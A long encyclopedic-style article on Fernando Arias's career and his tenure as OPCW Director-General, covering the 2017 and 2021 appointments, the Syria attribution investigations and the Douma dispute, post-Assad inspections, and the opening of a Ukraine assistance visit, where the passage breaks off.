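# Fernando Arias: Spanish Diplomat and Director-General of the OPCW, 2018–2026

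## Diplomatic career and the appointments of 2017 and 2021

Fernando Arias González is a Spanish career diplomat who headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, for two four-year terms. The first ran from 25 July 2018 to 24 July 2022 and the second from 25 July 2022 to 24 July 2026. He was the fourth Director-General since the organisation began work in 1997. Before his appointment, he had represented Spain at the OPCW since 2014.

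The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, which must declare any chemical weapons they hold and destroy them under international inspection. Inspectors also check their chemical industries, because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. When Arias stood for Director-General, Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the treaty, according to *Seven Vie for OPCW Director-General* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017), an article in Arms Control Today.

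### The powers of the office

The OPCW has three organs. All member states meet once a year in the Conference of the States Parties, which adopts the budget and takes the main decisions. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, supervises the work between Conferences. The Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, the staff of inspectors, scientists and officials.

According to the OPCW's web page *Director-General*, the Director-General is the highest authority in the Secretariat, reviews inspection reports and protects confidential information supplied by governments. The job also includes persuading the remaining states to join. A Director-General has some freedom to start new work. Sanders-Zakre, for example, credits Arias's predecessor, the Turkish diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü, with setting up the team that examines Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons.

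The OPCW's member states decide on money and policy, sometimes down to small sums. The *Report of the Eighty-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2017) records that in October 2017 the Council recommended that the Conference approve write-offs of €14,828.28 in bad debts and lost assets. In 2016, the Council had instructed the Director-General to report any unresolved doubts about Syria's compliance to each of its sessions. The Council and the Conference were responsible for deciding how to respond.

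A Director-General's report can still carry a good deal of weight. Arias had no vote when the states parties suspended Syria's rights under the Convention in April 2021. But the states agreed to restore those rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had taken the required measures, according to a summary of that year's Conference that Quinn (2021) wrote for the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental organisations.

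### From The Hague to The Hague, 1979–2018

Arias was born in Madrid in 1952. He earned a law degree from the city's Complutense University and a certificate in international studies from Spain's Diplomatic School, and entered the diplomatic service in 1979. His first posting was to the Spanish embassy in The Hague, where he returned as ambassador 35 years later.

Most of the dates for his middle career come from *H.E. Arias Gonzalez*, an interview for the Sofia News Agency (Hristova, 2005). He became deputy head of mission in Romania in 1983, in Mexico in 1990 and in Argentina in 1994. Spain made him ambassador to Mauritania in 1998 and to Mali in 1999. It did not create a permanent embassy in Bamako, Mali, until May 2006, by a decree in its official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2006), so Arias probably covered Mali from neighbouring Mauritania.

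He returned to Madrid to run protocol for the prime minister's office. The OPCW dates that job from 2000 to 2004, while Hristova gives 2001 as the start. In November 2004 he arrived in Sofia as ambassador to Bulgaria, and he also represented Spain in Macedonia, now North Macedonia, from there. Bulgaria was then preparing to join the European Union. Arias told Hristova that the European countries had been "very tough and demanding with us" during Spain's accession, and that the pressure had been useful.

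The gazette gives firmer dates from here on. *Real Decreto 367/2009, de 26 de marzo* (2009) ended his Bulgarian posting and gave a move to another post as the reason. That post was presumably in Beijing, where, according to the OPCW's biography, he was deputy head of mission at some point before his years at the United Nations. On 10 February 2012, *Real Decreto 362/2012, de 10 de febrero* (2012) named him permanent representative to the UN in New York. He stayed until 2013 and served as a vice-president of both the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. On 31 January 2014, *Real Decreto 58/2014, de 31 de enero* (2014) appointed him ambassador in The Hague. The ambassador there is also Spain's permanent representative to the OPCW.

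Spain had a seat on the Executive Council during part of this posting, and Arias was a vice-chairperson in 2017 and 2018. He was responsible for the chemical industry and other matters under Article VI of the Convention, on peaceful uses of chemicals. Between sessions he held informal consultations on these matters with other delegations. A German colleague, Wolfgang Rechenhofer, reported on the consultations in his place at the October 2017 session, where the Council chose Arias as Director-General.

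Spain also took a position on Syria, the subject that divided the Council most. According to a Reuters report republished by the Syrian news site Zaman al-Wasl, the United States tried to have the Council impose sanctions on those responsible for chemical attacks there, but gave up because Russia opposed it. Spain drafted an alternative text, which a majority supported, including Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Russia, China, Iran and Sudan opposed it. Arias was Spain's representative at the time, so the states that would later judge his impartiality had already seen his delegation take a side.

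### The contest of 2017

Üzümcü was due to leave in July 2018 after two terms. On 9 March 2017 the Council asked its chairperson to invite nominations by 23 June, a deadline set out in the OPCW's *Nomination by Spain of a Candidate for the Appointment* (2017). Spain nominated Arias at once, and the chairperson circulated his name on 31 March, a month before any of the names of the six rivals he would face that summer. Lie A Tjam, writing in Diplomat Magazine, a publication for the diplomatic corps in The Hague, counted an eighth candidate, from Tanzania, who dropped out early.

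The seven remaining candidates appeared before the Council in July. Each had ten minutes to present priorities, expected challenges and plans for managing the Secretariat, and then took questions from the five regional groups. The Council's chairperson, Sheikh Mohammed Belal of Bangladesh, told Sanders-Zakre that he planned to narrow the field through consultations, "confessional meetings" and, where appropriate, informal, non-binding straw polls. He planned the first poll for 13 September. If several candidates remained at the session of 10–13 October, the Council would hold a formal vote.

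That did not happen, because the governments of the weaker candidates withdrew them one by one. The dates below are those of the notes sent to Council members about each nomination and withdrawal, namely the OPCW's *Withdrawal by Iraq of a Candidate for Appointment* (2017) and its parallel notes on Burkina Faso, the Republic of Korea, Denmark, Lithuania and Hungary (all 2017).

| Candidate | Nominated by | Background | Nomination | Withdrawal |
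|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saywan Sabir Barzani | Iraq | Representative to the OPCW | 8 June | 21 September |
| Abdouraman Bary | Burkina Faso | Chemistry professor working for the UN Environment Programme | 31 May | 25 September |
| Kim Won-soo | Republic of Korea | UN disarmament chief until December 2016 | 2 May | 26 September |
| Jesper Vahr | Denmark | Ambassador to Israel | 4 May | 4 October |
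| Vaidotas Verba | Lithuania | Project co-ordinator in Ukraine for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 31 May | 5 October |
| Tibor Tóth | Hungary | Former head of the nuclear test-ban organisation | 4 May | 6 October |
| Fernando Arias | Spain | Representative to the OPCW | 31 March | none |

Press accounts get some of this wrong. The Diplomat in Spain (2017), a Madrid news site, listed Iran among the competing countries, but the OPCW's notes list Iraq. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *OPCW Council Selects New Leader*, called Verba a former Ukrainian ambassador, although he had represented Lithuania and only worked in Ukraine. She also reported that Verba and Arias were the last two candidates on 7 October. According to the notes, Verba left the race on 5 October and Tóth a day later, so the last two candidates were Tóth and Arias, and only Arias remained by 7 October.

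The poll results are less certain because the process was confidential and the Council's report gives no tallies. Sanders-Zakre attributed the withdrawals to poor showings in the polls. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), an industry body, reported in *OPCW elects new Director-General* that Arias won three successive votes by growing margins. The notice is not a very careful source, since it dates the OPCW's founding to 2013, sixteen years too late. But three candidates withdrew in late September and three in early October, which suggests more than one round of polling.

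Arias was not the obvious winner on paper. Sanders-Zakre's September article had identified Tóth and Kim as the two well-known figures in arms control. Tóth had run the test-ban organisation for eight years and had helped negotiate the Convention. Kim had overseen the UN's work with the joint UN–OPCW investigation in Syria. Bary was the only candidate with a scientific background. Arias had the advantage of working regularly with the Council's delegations, but so did Barzani, who was the first to leave the race.

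Anonymous sources told The Diplomat in Spain that the choice showed trust in Spain's impartiality at a time when the Council was split over Syria. This reading flatters Spain, but it has some support. Russia, China, Iran and Sudan, the four states that had opposed the Spanish text on Syria, all took part in the October session as Council members, and the Council still reached its recommendation by consensus. By then, however, Arias was the only candidate left, so the consensus is weak evidence of whom each state had wanted in September.

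The Council formally recommended Arias on 13 October 2017. The Conference, which had accepted all of the Council's previous choices, appointed him on 30 November and authorised its chairperson to sign a contract with him, according to the OPCW's *Appointment of the Director-General* (2017). The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog member states appoint new chief* (2017) gives the same date, but the OPCW's biography of Arias mistakenly gives December.

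### The programme

Arias had campaigned on preventing the re-emergence of chemical weapons, bringing new technology into the OPCW's work, fighting terrorism and reaching out to the public. The first goal was close to what Belal had wanted from any new Director-General, and the timing helps explain why. Member states had by then destroyed about 95 percent of the chemical weapons they had declared, and Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in late September, during the contest. The OPCW had been built largely around supervising destruction and would soon need other work.

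Sanders-Zakre's short summary of Arias's programme does not mention Syria, although John Hart of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had told her in August that staying impartial and credible on Syria was the biggest challenge of Üzümcü's tenure and would remain a challenge. After his appointment, Arias hinted at how he would approach such disputes when he told the Conference that he intended to play an "active and, at the same time, discrete [presumably 'discreet'] role in tackling any situation" (Diplomat Magazine, *Ambassador Fernando Arias of Spain appointed next OPCW Director-General*, 2017).

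He took office on 25 July 2018, a month after the states parties voted to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. On his first day he described his main obligations as safeguarding the Convention and protecting the organisation's future, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Ambassador Fernando Arias Assumes Office as OPCW Director-General* (2018). On 24 August, Spain named María Jesús Alonso Jiménez to succeed him at the embassy, in *Real Decreto 1070/2018, de 24 de agosto* (2018).

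### Reappointment without a rival

Arias was the only candidate for the second appointment, in 2021, and Russia objected to how this had come about. On 8 October, Alexander Shulgin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, complained to the Russian news agency Interfax that nobody had formally declared a competition for the post. He argued that this departed drastically from the organisation's practice and denied other member states an equal chance to put forward their own candidates (Interfax, *No competition in OPCW director general election campaign*).

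Shulgin then told the agency that the head of the Secretariat should have "an impeccable reputation" and act without bias towards any member. "Ideally, that's how it should be," he said. He made no specific charge against Arias in those remarks, but they clearly imply criticism of him.

The process did differ from that of 2017, when the Council issued an open invitation with a deadline and seven states had candidates in the running by July. But Üzümcü had reached his term limit in 2017, so the post was certain to fall vacant, whereas in 2021 Arias could lawfully serve again and the states first had to decide whether they wanted a change. Shulgin's complaint is stronger as a point about openness, because without a call for nominations, a government that wanted a change had no regular opportunity to propose one.

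The question reached the Conference that met from 29 November to 3 December 2021. Its rules give a dissatisfied state considerable leverage. The Conference tries to decide by consensus, but any member can ask for a roll-call vote. The chairperson must then defer the matter for 24 hours and consult members individually to seek agreement. If that fails, a substantive decision needs the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting.

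Quinn reported that one state, left unnamed, spoke against Arias's reappointment. No delegation objected when the decision came up for adoption, and it passed by consensus. Reluctance to force votes cannot explain why the opponents held back, because the same Conference held four roll calls. One was on a Russian proposal to vote separately on passages of the annual report about the team that identifies perpetrators in Syria. Another was on the budget, which passed by 102 votes to 12 with 18 abstentions, well above the two-thirds threshold. A vote on Arias would probably have had a similar result and would have put on record how few states opposed him.

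In Quinn's account, Brazil's delegate came closest to answering Russia, interpreting the wide support for a second term as recognition of Arias's diplomatic skills. The delegate praised his "steady hand" and listed the problems he would face, including "the stifling polarization which undermines trust in this organization".

### The succession

The Convention limits a Director-General to eight years in office, so Arias, like Üzümcü before him, could not serve a third term. Several governments put forward candidates in 2025, and the field narrowed much as it had in 2017. Hungary withdrew András Kocsis on 18 September, the date of the OPCW's *Withdrawal by the Permanent Representation of Hungary of a Candidate* (2025). According to the corresponding notes on Tunisia (2025), Ecuador (2025) and Estonia (2025), those countries withdrew Sabri Bachtobji on 19 September, Andrés Terán Parral on 1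 October and Tiina Intelmann on 8 October, the second day of the Council's autumn session. In November 2025 the Conference appointed the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, who took over from Arias in July 2026.

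## Naming the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria

A month before Arias took office, the states parties gave the Technical Secretariat the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, which it had never done alone. Since 2014 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had determined whether chemicals had been used as weapons there, but it could not say who had used them. From 2015 a separate body, the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, did that under a mandate from the UN Security Council. It blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in late 2017, which left nobody to identify the perpetrators of later attacks.

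### The decision of June 2018

Eleven states, most of them Western, called a special session of the Conference to fill the gap. Britain submitted a draft with 30 co-sponsors. The Conference rejected five amendments and then adopted the draft on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's review of the year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Spain voted in favour.

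In paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (C-SS-4/DEC.3, 2018), the member states told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators wherever the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons in Syria and the joint OPCW-UN body had not issued a report. The Secretariat had to send its results to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and to preserve its evidence for the UN mechanism that prepares case files on crimes in Syria for the courts. The decision also allows the Director-General to help any member state that asks to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks on its territory.

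In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that no OPCW organ had a mandate to attribute responsibility and that states could create one only by amending the Convention. It added that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major part of that power. Iran also argued that the Convention gave the Secretariat no such right, while Syria called the decision politicised and said its sponsors had used threats to pass it.

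The supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope and review compliance. These powers are fairly broad, and the Security Council argument works only if naming a perpetrator is itself coercive, since the investigators cannot punish anyone. Opposition extended beyond Syria's allies, with South Africa, the Philippines and India also voting against the decision. India told the Conference that it aimed to strengthen the Convention, according to the Embassy of India in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018).

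### Staff and money

Two days after taking office, Arias told the states parties in the OPCW's *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2018) that the Secretariat had begun planning and would add the costs to its 2019 budget proposal. Opponents of the decision then contested the budget. In October 2018, the budget won 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the required two thirds of members. The full Conference passed it in November by 99 votes to 27. The Conference also voted, by 94 to 26, to set up a special fund for the new team's computer systems with €677,750 left over from 2016. China and Russia proposed that a working group review Arias's plans first, but only 30 states supported the proposal.

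The regular budget did not cover all of the work. McLeish reported in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that the Secretariat needed €1.3 million in voluntary contributions for 2019, and that ten governments and the European Union had met this target by October. All ten governments were Western or allied, which made it easy for critics to question who was paying for the findings. Russia also tried to block the 2020 budget over this funding, but lost by 106 votes to 19. Some states that had opposed the 2018 decision, including South Africa and the Philippines, voted for the budget. They may not have changed their minds, because failure to pass a budget could have left the whole agency unable to operate, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*.

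The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 under Arias's authority. It had a coordinator, investigators, analysts, a legal adviser and an information specialist, who kept their files on computers not connected to outside networks. Syria had announced in April that it would not give the coordinator a visa.

The Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in at least 39 incidents since April 2014, and the joint UN body had attributed six of them. The team chose nine of the rest to investigate, based on the number of casualties, the evidence already in hand and the chance of finding more, according to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019). Arias's budget programme set a target of three investigations a year from 2019 to 2021, according to Gulf Today's *OPCW draws up list of Syria probes* (2019).

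### Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016

The team had its best physical evidence in its most recent case, in Kafr Zeita, a rebel-held town north of Hama. On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow industrial gas cylinder hit the side of a valley there, about 300 metres from a hospital built in a cave. The gas injured 35 people whom investigators later identified by name and affected dozens more, but nobody died.

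The Fact-Finding Mission obtained the cylinder in April 2017 but did not report until 31 January 2022. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the cylinder had been used as a weapon, but its mandate did not extend to identifying who was responsible (OPCW, 2022). The inquiry to identify the perpetrators ran from March 2024 to December 2025. Investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside experts (OPCW, 2026).

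The investigators began with four scenarios. In the first, someone released a chemical on the ground and planted a used cylinder beside it. In the second, there was no chemical, only an empty cylinder and people acting as casualties. In the third, the cylinder was dropped from the air, and in the fourth, it was delivered by a rocket or artillery piece.

Two laboratories tested rust from the cylinder and found seven times as much chloride at the neck as on the body. In the paint, a fatty acid that forms on contact with reactive chlorine was 21 times more concentrated at the neck. Both results fit liquefied chlorine pouring out of the top. Chlorine gas strips the zinc from brass and leaves a red-brown surface, which corrosion soon covers. Photographs from the next morning show this colour on the cylinder's brass valve, so the cylinder could not have been left over from an old attack.

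Another expert simulated the impact that would produce the dents and found that the cylinder had struck at about 120 metres per second, almost at right angles to the slope. Nothing nearby was high enough for anyone to have dropped it by hand. A trajectory expert then ran more than 40,000 simulated drops. The drops that matched were from a helicopter above 550 metres, or above 800 if it was flying slowly, or from a plane below 150 metres. The team rejected the plane as tactically implausible, and 20 witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

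The investigators used a process of elimination to find where the helicopter came from. Thirteen airbases were within range. Rebels, who had no aircraft, held six of them, and Aleppo airport was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed helicopters of the right type, the Mi-8/17, at four of the remaining six. At least five people who watched for aircraft pointed to Hama. Documents and at least one witness indicated that the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, controlled several of the helicopters there.

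This last part of the argument is the weakest. In September 2025 Syria's new authorities handed over Hama's flight records for the day, which show no matching take-off. Experts told the team that Syrian forces might well have left a chemical mission out of the log. That is plausible, but it means that the only document that could have tested the finding is no longer a reliable check. The team also could not authenticate recordings of the alleged radio traffic, and it did not visit the site. Its case for Hama therefore depends on witnesses, the process of elimination and the resemblance to later attacks that it had itself attributed to the Tiger Forces.

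The team applies the standard of "reasonable grounds", which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry also use this standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. On 21 January 2026 the Secretariat published the conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder. The Secretariat blacked out the officers' names. The report went to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and the team compiled its evidence for the UN mechanism that assists prosecutors. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention.

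### Five reports, seven incidents

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Casualties | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 16 affected | Syrian air force |
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | At least 30 affected | Syrian air force |
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 60 affected | Syrian air force |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | 12 affected | Syrian air force, under Tiger Forces control |
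| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 killed, dozens affected | Syrian air force, under Tiger Forces control |
| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | 11 affected | Islamic State |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 injured, dozens affected | Syrian air force, under Tiger Forces control |

The work went much more slowly than Arias had planned. By January 2026 the team had reported on six of the nine incidents it chose in 2019, and on none of the three from April 2014. Kafr Zeita was a later addition. The Marea finding shows that the team was willing to name one of the government's enemies, but it was a weak test of the team's independence because no member state was going to defend Islamic State.

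### The dispute over Douma

Douma, a rebel-held town outside Damascus, was the hardest case for Arias. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the attack there, so any finding about the attack also bore on whether the bombing was justified.

The Fact-Finding Mission published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, likely molecular chlorine, had been used as a weapon (OPCW 2019). In May a group of British-based academics who disputed the attacks posted a leaked study by Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee. Henderson had examined the two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean that rebels had staged the scene. The OPCW replied that the study dealt with responsibility, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's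 mandate, and told Henderson to pass it to the new identification team.

The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, was the main author of the mission's first draft and had left the OPCW in 2018. Whelan (2026) objects to two omissions from the final report. The first is that German military toxicologists, whom the mission consulted in June 2018, had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The second is that the chlorinated compounds in samples from the site were, in Whelan's view, at levels one would expect to find anywhere. Whelan wrote to Arias about the toxicologists in March 2019 and asked for a meeting. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of the secrecy agreement, and the meeting never took place. According to Whelan, the OPCW's evidence in a later court case includes a message in which Arias's chief of cabinet told two colleagues, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this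 person."

Whelan took the complaint to a sympathetic panel in Brussels that October under the name "Alex", and WikiLeaks published internal documents over the following weeks. Arias defended the report at the Conference in November, as Arab News reported. He had opened an inquiry in July into the leak of Henderson's study, which ended in February 2020 with the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The investigators interviewed 29 people and accused both inspectors of deliberately breaching confidentiality, but found insufficient evidence that Whelan had leaked the study.

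Arias went further than the inquiry required. He told member states that the two were not whistleblowers but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". His better argument was that they had incomplete information. Whelan had left the team by August 2018, seven months before it finished its work.

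Russia treated the leaks as support for its claim that rebels had staged the attack, but Whelan says the letter to Arias disputed only how the OPCW had investigated, not whether a chemical attack had happened. The draft did not rule out a chemical attack either, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a piece on a Middle East website whose author has long argued against the critics. The draft listed a "non chemical-related incident" as one possible explanation of the deaths.

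The critics' strongest argument concerns the toxicologists' advice. Aaron Maté, a journalist for The Grayzone who has championed the inspectors, made this argument in a speech to a UN meeting, published as *Aaron Mate at UN*. He said that senior officials removed the finding based on the German toxicologists' advice from the team's original report and added unsupported conclusions. According to Maté, they withdrew that version after Whelan protested but never published the advice. The OPCW replied that the inspectors who drafted the 2018 interim report had agreed in writing to the published version. That answers the charge that the OPCW forged their views, but it does not explain why the final report left out an expert opinion that the mission had sought and that went against its conclusion.

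The identification team's January 2023 report addressed much of the substance of the dispute. The team used its own experts, considered the staging theory and concluded that a helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped the cylinders. It matched the cylinders' construction to that of weapons used at Ltamenah and Saraqib. Both cylinders had the kind of metal cradle that Syrian forces used to make a cylinder fall nose first, and both lacked the safety caps that protect the valves. These findings are a good answer to Henderson's study, which offered only probabilities.

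The team also responded on the cause of death, finding that one cylinder had released chlorine at very high concentrations into an inhabited apartment building, where it killed 43 people. The concentration matters because chlorine seldom kills so many people in the open air. The team's conclusion did not depend on the chlorinated compounds alone. The OPCW said that it rested on the "convergence" of several separate analyses, as quoted in The Atlas News' *OPCW investigation blames Syrian military for 2018 chemical attack in Douma* (2023).

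The evidence that government forces carried out a chlorine attack is considerably stronger than it was in 2019, and no comparable evidence supports the claim that rebels staged it. The complaint about disclosure is still valid. Arias could have addressed it with little downside by publishing the toxicologists' opinion and the mission's reasons for departing from it.

### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan, whom Arias had censured and barred from future OPCW employment, appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal found the organisation had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied due process, and that it awarded €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs.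 Whelan had originally asked for €350,000. The tribunal ruled about six months before Whelan's supporters publicised the judgment in April 2026.

The ruling is a defeat for Arias, who had publicly condemned two former employees based on a procedure that was unfair to at least one of them. The judges did not rule on what happened in Douma, as even Almassian, who supports Whelan, says.

Whelan also regards the case as an admission that the OPCW withheld evidence, and ScheerPost's *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026) makes the same argument. According to both, the OPCW acknowledged in its pleadings that the mission had consulted the German toxicologists and that it had kept this confidential. That supports the complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the toxicologists were right about the cause of death.

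### The suspension of Syria's rights

The team's findings had consequences within the OPCW well before the Douma report. In July 2020 the Executive Council condemned Syria over the attacks on Ltamenah. According to HSToday, a security news site, the Council reasoned that Syria could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons if it had used some in 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons and production sites it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration of 2013.

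In October Arias reported that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. No member had ever lost rights in this way. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in any OPCW body, but it remained a member with all its obligations.

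The suspension was to last until Arias reported to the Council that Syria had completed all three steps. The last step was the most demanding, because the Secretariat could not determine what Syria had once possessed without records and witnesses that the government controlled. Arias never made such a report while Bashar al-Assad was in power, and Syria regained its rights only in July 2026.

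## Syria after Assad, Ukraine and other allegations

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, and the OPCW gained access to sites, documents and witnesses that Syria had kept from it for more than a decade. The next day the Technical Secretariat reminded Syria in a diplomatic note that its obligations continued. On 12 December the Executive Council met at Arias's initiative. The new authorities asked Qatar to represent them in The Hague, and on 22 January 2025 the Secretariat sent the Qatari mission a nine-point action plan for Syria and a second note about securing weapons sites. Arias set out this timeline in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

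On 8 February he went to Damascus, becoming the first Director-General to visit Syria. He met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, who both accepted all of the OPCW's mandates. His delegation included a member of the Investigation and Identification Team, which Assad's government had never allowed into the country. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Council credited Qatar and Arias's visit with an "instrumental role" in the new relationship.

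Inspections began in March. On 1 June Arias created the Office of Special Missions, which combined the Fact-Finding Mission, the Investigation and Identification Team and the team that checks Syria's declaration. He could reorganise his staff but not give them new mandates. He also used the new office to prepare for cases outside Syria. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), he told the Council that the office would keep the Secretariat ready for any new request from a member state.

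In June, Syria signed an agreement on the legal protection of OPCW staff. The Secretariat postponed a trip because of Israeli air strikes on 16 July. Arias attributed the strikes only to "a neighbouring country". On 23 October, the Secretariat opened an office in Damascus, where teams worked in rotation.

Funding remained a problem. The Convention requires Syria to destroy any chemical weapons found on its territory, but al-Shaibani had told the Council in March that the country lacked the means. Seven months later, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Arias complained that "not enough has happened" in response. He reminded the states that in 2013 they had been in Syria, with money, before operations started. On 8 October the Council gave him the legal tool he wanted by authorising rapid on-site destruction of weapons too dangerous to guard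 or move, provided that the Secretariat could verify the result, protect people and the environment, and preserve evidence of past attacks.

By March 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. Its teams had visited 20 locations and collected 19 samples, and Syria had handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. But 19 of the 26 issues with Syria's declaration were still unresolved, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

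### The missing cylinders

In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Arias thought Syria might have to declare them as chemical weapons. The Secretariat and Syria postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. On 10 December, the Secretariat reminded Syria in writing to preserve suspected sites.

A team finally reached the base on 27 January 2026. It found 14 large, empty storage containers but no cylinders. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard, the team saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders.

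The known facts fit poor control over a military base at least as well as concealment. The timing looks bad for Syria, because the cylinders left the base two weeks after the written reminder and were already gone when Syria supplied the information needed for a safe visit on 4 January. But Syrian officials reported the loss themselves, and the army opened an investigation.

Arias sent Syria a formal note on 28 January and circulated it to all member states a week later. He told the Council that a 2013 decision required him to share such information. His long explanation suggests that some delegations would have preferred him to handle the matter quietly.

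In March, threats forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria. They returned in April, and in early May a team went to several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Arias had said in November that he expected to find parts of the hidden programme in the north-west, around Latakia and Tartus. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and chemicals it had yet to identify. Before this find, the Secretariat had argued for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, mostly on the basis of samples, documents and inconsistencies.

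### The return of Syria's rights

Under the 2021 suspension, Syria could regain its rights only after Arias reported that it had completed the three measures the Council had demanded. On 24 November 2025, he told the Conference that the measures were "yet to be completed" and that the Conference could decide how to proceed.

Four days later, in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The states replaced a test of completion with one of progress and said the decision set no precedent.

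On 24 May 2026 Arias reported that Syria had not completed any of the three measures. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration, adding facilities, munitions, materials and storage sites. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 states sponsoring the decision. Fadel Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, a commentary for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, that 19 issues were still open on 29 June. The Council also approved a plan for verifying the destruction of Category 3 weapons (unfilled munitions and equipment) at Al-Qutayfah, and arrangements for inspecting storage sites there and in Homs.

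Arias welcomed the July decisions as "a robust framework for advancing the next phase" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). This is consistent with what he had said in November, because he never certified that Syria had met the original condition. The states had a reasonable case for dropping that condition. They had suspended a government that obstructed inspectors, and its successor was opening sites while trying to piece together the details of a programme it had not run. Even so, the OPCW gave up some leverage while most of the work remained. A government facing a similar suspension will probably cite Syria's case, regardless of the text's wording on precedent.

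### A technical assistance visit to Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Convention, and each accused the other of using toxic chemicals in the war. In October 2025 Ukraine told the Council that it had documented almost 11,000 Russian uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals and that 2,862 of its servicemen had sought medical care. Many of the allegations on both sides concerned riot control agents, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Arias explained in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024) that the ban exists because an irritant can force soldiers out of their trenches, where the enemy can shoot them.

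The OPCW had a standing investigation in Syria but not in Ukraine, which instead asked for technical assistance visits under Article VIII of the Convention. The first dealt with an incident near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards heard a drone and then an object hitting the ground. One of them found a metal grenade in a trench. It was marked "RG-Vo" in Cyrillic. He noticed a pungent smell, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Two days later, investigators from Ukraine's security service filmed themselves collecting the grenade and two soil samples.

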